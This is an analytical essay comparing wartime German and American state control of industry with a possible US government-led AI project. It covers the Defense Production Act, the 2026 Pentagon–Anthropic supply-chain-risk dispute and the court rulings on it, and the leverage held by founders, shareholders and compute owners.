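Thilo Albers, Charlotte Bartels and Moritz Schularick estimate that the share of German wealth held by the richest 1 percent has roughly halved since 1895. Nearly all of the fall came between 1914 and 1952, a period that included two wars, an inflation and a depression. Many individual families still stayed rich. The Quandts, who had used camp prisoners to make batteries, went on to control BMW. Günther Quandt never stood trial at Nuremberg, and a German tribunal classed him as a mere follower of the Nazis.

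Famous families can give a misleading impression, because few people write about the ones that lost their fortunes. Daria Tisch and Emma Ischinsky compared Germany's largest fortunes in 2019 with lists of millionaires from just before the First World War, and could trace fewer than a tenth of them back that far. But this comparison spans a century, so it doesn't isolate what happened in 1945. A better test would be to take the richest families of 1938, record where their factories stood and what they did in the war, and see which were still rich in 1960.

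### Payments to forced laborers

For decades German companies mostly denied owing former forced laborers anything, arguing that they had acted for the state, but a few settled. In 1957 the company that was winding up IG Farben agreed to pay DM 30 million, chiefly to Jewish survivors of Monowitz, who generally received DM 5,000 or less each. Flick refused to pay up to his death in 1972. His former group paid DM 5 million in 1986, after his son had sold it to Deutsche Bank.

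Class actions in American courts changed the companies' position in the late 1990s, because many had large businesses in the United States. In 2000 the German government and industry set up a foundation called Remembrance, Responsibility and Future with DM 10 billion, half from each. More than 6,000 companies contributed, including many that had not existed during the war, and their contributions were tax-deductible. In return, the American government agreed to advise its courts to dismiss such claims.

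Former prisoners of concentration camps and ghettos could receive up to DM 15,000 (about €7,700). People the Nazis had deported to work in industry could generally receive up to DM 5,000 (about €2,600), and farm workers often got less. Most prisoners of war got nothing. By 2007 the foundation had paid about €4.4 billion to 1.66 million people, an average of about €2,600 each. Most of the foreigners who had worked in wartime Germany had died before the payments began.

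## What does this record suggest about a government-led AI project?

The wartime record suggests that the US government could punish or replace a single AI company fairly easily, but would depend heavily on the industry as a whole. In a government-led AI project, a state directs the development of the most capable AI systems for national security. The United States had no such project in early December 2026. Its government had tried to make one company change its terms, agreed a voluntary accord with several others, and set up a task force to recommend what the government's role should be.

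### Who uses the precedent?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a project to build superhuman AI. He thought the AI companies would more or less voluntarily join a venture with the government and the big cloud firms, rather than be confiscated, and that their researchers would move to a secure site.

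Aschenbrenner's best argument for a government-led project is about theft. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He doubts that a startup can protect it from a foreign intelligence service. He also thinks decisions about a technology this powerful belong in a military chain of command, not with a chief executive. The Manhattan Project is an imperfect precedent because it began before there was an atomic industry, whereas an AI project would have to impose secrecy on companies whose staff already know how the models work.

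Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), expect the government to gain control through many smaller measures. It could vet employees, set security rules, demand reports, restrict exports and attach conditions to contracts. Their best argument is that each of these steps is cheaper and legally safer than taking over a company, and gives the company's managers a reason to keep working hard. The War Production Board's record supports their view. The Board controlled what companies made without owning them, though it took most of 1942 to get its own measures to work together.

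In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AI by name. The case for it is that the first country to build AI with general human abilities might gain a lasting military advantage, and that companies building products for customers may neglect defense and security. The commission suggested long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a top priority rating for their supplies. These measures have little to do with Los Alamos, but American officials used much the same methods to get aircraft engines in 1941.

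President Trump invoked the same precedent in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science. His order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter). He directed the Department of Energy to combine its computers and scientific data with models from companies and universities, but the order didn't put the government in charge of the companies' own research.

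Critics say a government-led AI project is unnecessary and could do harm. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice a project on this scale and either sabotage it or speed up its own. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), worried more about power at home, because a single project would have no American competitor to keep it in check. Another argument is that government money is less necessary than it was in 1940, when the government paid for factories because companies wouldn't. In 2026 investors were already paying for data centers without being asked.

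These writers disagree less about ownership than the word "nationalization" suggests. Even Aschenbrenner would leave private companies a large role in the work. They disagree mainly about policy control, meaning who decides what the companies build, how fast they build it, and who may use it.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president some of the powers the War Production Board had. He can require a company to accept an order he considers necessary for national defense and to fill it before other orders. He can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government can also lend money, promise to buy a product, or install its own equipment in a private factory, much as the Defense Plant Corporation did.

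The act also lets officials demand information. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Another section gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements at the government's request. This protection could matter if AI companies wanted to agree on safety measures or a slower pace.

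The act doesn't let the president take over a company, dismiss its managers or take its shares. Compulsory orders can't cover employment contracts either, so an official might order a model from a company but couldn't order a researcher to work on it. The 1950 version let the government requisition equipment, but that power expired in 1953.

Wartime seizure law went further, because it gave officers authority over a plant's managers. But the Smith-Connally Act has expired, and under *Youngstown* a president would need new authority from Congress or an existing law that applies. The 1948 draft law still lets the government take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials", so lawyers would have to argue over whether an AI model is either, much as they argued over whether wartime seizure law covered Montgomery Ward's warehouses.

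If the Pentagon issued a compulsory order for a model from a company whose standard contract forbids using it to direct weapons, the company might be able to refuse. The act's regulations let a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it doesn't supply. The company would say that the ban on directing weapons is one of its regular terms. The government would answer that it wants the same model as everyone else, and that a private contract can't override a defense order. The company would have a better case for refusing if it had to retrain the model to do the work, because it would then have to make a new product.

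Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, though a few sections, including the one on voluntary agreements, are permanent. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, so any later use of the powers that lapse depends on further extensions. The compulsory powers may therefore not be in force at a given time, including December 2026.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had supplied defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. The Pentagon had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal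 autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

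Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. As Judge Rita Lin later noted, these threats contradicted each other, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

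Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

That last order could have done the most damage. Read literally, it covered Amazon and Google, which worked for the military and supplied much of Anthropic's computing power. An AI company can't operate without computers, just as a wartime manufacturer couldn't operate without steel. Lin later ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott.

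Officials evidently still wanted Anthropic's best work after calling the company a danger to national security. Talks continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic briefed officials on a new model called Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

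### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| How the law defines the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
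| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, the cause was a contract dispute |
| Result | The court set aside the designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

The Pentagon's best argument was that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might refuse to let it use a product during a military operation. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its restrictions. Speaking for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty.

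But the Pentagon's own memorandum went further and suggested that Anthropic might secretly disable or alter Claude. Anthropic gave Lin evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin also found that the military restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. This is strong evidence that Anthropic couldn't sabotage a model already in use, but weaker evidence about the next model, which Anthropic would have to train.

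The appeals court focused on Claude's training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic, by its own admission, encoded restrictions into Claude, and that this could count as manipulating the product even if the company meant well. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate", like the words around it, as covering only subversive or deceptive acts.

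Her reading seems safer, given how much the majority's would allow. Nearly every software supplier can send updates or cut off a customer who hasn't paid, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that a company able to do either might now count as a supply chain risk.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic during Anthropic's years of public advocacy on AI safety, and concluded that the contract dispute was the cause. Lin relied on the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and on a memorandum that complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Both explanations are probably partly right. There would have been no ban without the contract dispute, but an ordinary one wouldn't have led the government to forbid other companies to deal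 with Anthropic.

The case was still open in early December. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its work, but the decision didn't bar other agencies from using it.

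### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government mostly used voluntary measures with the rest of the industry. A June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity provided for the National Security Agency to run voluntary tests of models. On 29 September, technology executives signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems worked as designed, and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The accord depended on goodwill, as did a wartime company's promise to convert its plant, but there was no equivalent of the War Production Board to enforce it.

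Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He had recently decided that "super intelligence" was a better name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, which gives it until early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) says it will also review how companies report breaches and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) adds that it won't operate as a research laboratory. The closest wartime body is the advisory commission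 of May 1940. Roosevelt's administration took another twenty months to move from that commission to the War Production Board, which it created only after the United States was attacked.

Some executives have taken on government roles while keeping their jobs. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four senior technologists, including executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as part-time lieutenant colonels. The arrangement resembles that of the dollar-a-year men.

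The companies still set their own pace. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would spend an extra six weeks on each new model before its main training, at least until January. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Amodei gave safety as the reason and moved more than 100 employees to security and related work. American steelmakers had similar freedom in early 1941 but had lost much of it by the following spring. Nobody in Washington had comparable power over Anthropic's schedule.

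### Who pays for the plant?

Private investors and customers pay for AI infrastructure today. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised about $81.3 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that the company's filings disclosed about $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about twice what Americans spent on industrial facilities during the war, which was $25 billion, or very roughly $450 billion in today's prices. However, Anthropic's commitments run for years and include rented computers, and the economy is far larger now.

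Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing from December 2026. At that rate, a year of payments to this one supplier would be about as much as the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945, adjusted for inflation.

Of the wartime companies, Degussa most resembles an American AI company. It had plenty of money but couldn't build without the state's help. An AI company also has capital, but its data centers need electricity, land and permits, and its chips come from a few suppliers. On finance alone, the comparison suggests that the government would depend on the companies' owners, because a government that hasn't paid for the data centers can't take them back when a lease ends. Officials could still favor one company over another, as Johannes Eckell did in Germany.

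This could change quickly. After early 2027 either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice. If investors lost confidence and companies began to cancel, the government might have to decide whether to finance data centers itself. It would then be in much the same position as in 1940, and could ask for ownership in return.

### Who has the know-how?

The government has no laboratory that could take over from the companies that train the most capable models. Pentagon officials can test a model before they use it, but a deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. The government therefore needs the company again every time it wants a better model.

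The closest matches to a government-led AI project are IG Farben's work on synthetic rubber and DuPont's work at Hanford. Both companies used their know-how to bargain with the state. These cases strongly suggest that the government would depend on the people who do the work.

But several American companies can train advanced models, whereas IG Farben had a near-monopoly. Know-how therefore protects the AI industry more than it protects any one company.

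### Is the government the main customer?

Military orders filled American factories from 1942, so a company that refused them often had little else to make. AI companies depend less on military orders because they sell mostly to businesses and the public. For example, the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, enough for about two days of the computing Anthropic expects to rent from SpaceX.

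The closest wartime parallel to today's AI owners is Henry Ford, who had other customers when he refused the British engine order in 1940. This suggests that AI owners are more independent than wartime manufacturers were.

The 2026 dispute shows why AI companies shouldn't rely too much on private customers to protect them from government pressure. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the ban, and the company told Lin that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government could therefore threaten far more of Anthropic's income than it had ever paid the company.

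We don't know how bad the losses would have been, because Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The dispute didn't ruin Anthropic, whose reported value rose from $380 billion in February to more than $900 billion by September. But this growth isn't good evidence that a ban in full force would have been harmless.

### Can one company replace another?

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September, six months after the ban, the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models within weeks. Knudsen had done much the same when he replaced Ford with Packard. This suggests that an individual owner could be replaced, at least in government work.

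The Pentagon didn't necessarily escape Anthropic's terms by replacing the company. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic lost its place. OpenAI says its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' limits may be worded differently in ways that matter, and Amodei privately called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Still, if every leading company insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by changing suppliers.

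The Ruhr steelmakers' united front failed in 1937, when Göring had a state company he could use instead of theirs. The American government could probably divide AI companies by offering contracts to whichever accepted its terms first, but it has no state company that could train a leading model if they all refused.

### Can staff and models leave?

An AI project's staff and model weights are easier to move than a steel mill. Researchers can resign, and the weights fit on storage devices that a person could carry. The nearest example in this record is the optical company Zeiss, whose managers and scientists started again in western Germany after it lost its works at Jena.

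Researchers' ability to leave suggests that a government-led AI project would depend on their cooperation. The Defense Production Act can't compel them to work, and some have shown that they would take sides. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. If a government took over a company against its staff's wishes, many of the best researchers might leave for a rival or go abroad.

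If officials seized a model's weights, they could keep using the model without its owner's help, provided they had the computers and people to run it. But its value would fall as competitors trained better ones. Anthropic estimates that it is six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese developers. If that's right, an Anthropic model seized today would lose its lead within about a year unless someone trained a successor.

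The ease of copying also gives the government its best reason to intervene, since an AI company has to guard a file rather than town-sized plants like the Manhattan Project's. Officials might require secure buildings, background checks and limits on travel, which would take away some of the company's operating control even if its owners kept everything else.

### Does the emergency have an end?

American owners in the Second World War could expect the controls to end with the fighting, and most of the controls did end soon afterwards. Competition with China over AI has no agreed end point. A company that was first to build a very powerful system would still have to protect and improve it, so officials could keep saying the emergency continued.

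The most relevant case is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a state monopoly after the fighting ended. Germany's Four Year Plan also began in peacetime. These cases suggest that in an emergency without an end, owners would be displaced or would at least permanently lose control over policy.

It may also make strong measures harder to start. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's ban, partly because the country was in "an active military conflict", which the court weighed against the financial risk to one company. Judges might be less deferential in a long rivalry without fighting. Congress passed the Smith-Connally Act during a world war, and would need a strong reason to pass a similar law for AI.

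### Founders, shareholders and compute owners

A takeover wouldn't affect everyone who has power over an AI company in the same way. Some possible measures, judged by how similar ones worked in the war, might divide the losses like this:

| Measure | Founders and top managers | Shareholders | Owners of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government orders | Lose some say over who uses the model | Still receive payment | Little direct effect |
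| Rationing of computing power | Can't decide alone what to train | Lose expected growth | Still receive payment, but can't freely choose customers |
| Excess profits tax | Keep their positions | Lose income | Lose income |
| Compulsory security rules | Lose some operating control | Bear part of the cost | Bear costs, but may win government work |
| Temporary seizure | May lose their positions | Keep title | May keep running the site |

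Founders have the most to lose in a dispute over policy. Like Harry Dodge of S. A. Woods, Amodei refused a government condition on principle while his company was doing useful work. Dodge lost control of his factory because the Army could find another company to run it. A founder whose researchers would leave with him is better protected, but he depends more on their loyalty than on his shares. If they would work just as well for someone else, the government could remove him and keep the company, as Germany did with several chief executives.

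An emergency project needs shareholders less once they have paid for the data centers, whereas it needs researchers every day. This makes shareholders an easy target for taxes and limits on profit, which took a large part of the extra earnings in both wartime economies. But AI companies keep going back to investors for more money, while established wartime manufacturers mostly didn't. Heavy taxes on AI profits could cut off the private finance that makes a government project unnecessary.

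Data center owners most closely resemble the wartime industrialists because their plants are large, fixed and expensive, and the state can find, inspect and ration them. A government that wanted one company to train a model first could direct computing power to it, much as the War Production Board directed copper. The owners would keep their property and still collect rent, and they might welcome a customer that couldn't go bankrupt.

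Their main weakness is that they may rely on only a few tenants. SpaceX attributed 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to one customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. If the government had enforced its ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic that autumn, SpaceX, a major military contractor, would have had to choose between its largest known tenant and its work for the Pentagon.

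Elon Musk is a founder and large shareholder of SpaceX, which he controls, and the company both owns compute and trains its own models. If the government rationed the use of his data centers, he could lose rent from a competitor and gain priority for his own research, or the reverse. Friedrich Flick had similarly mixed interests in 1937, when he owned both steelworks and ore mines.
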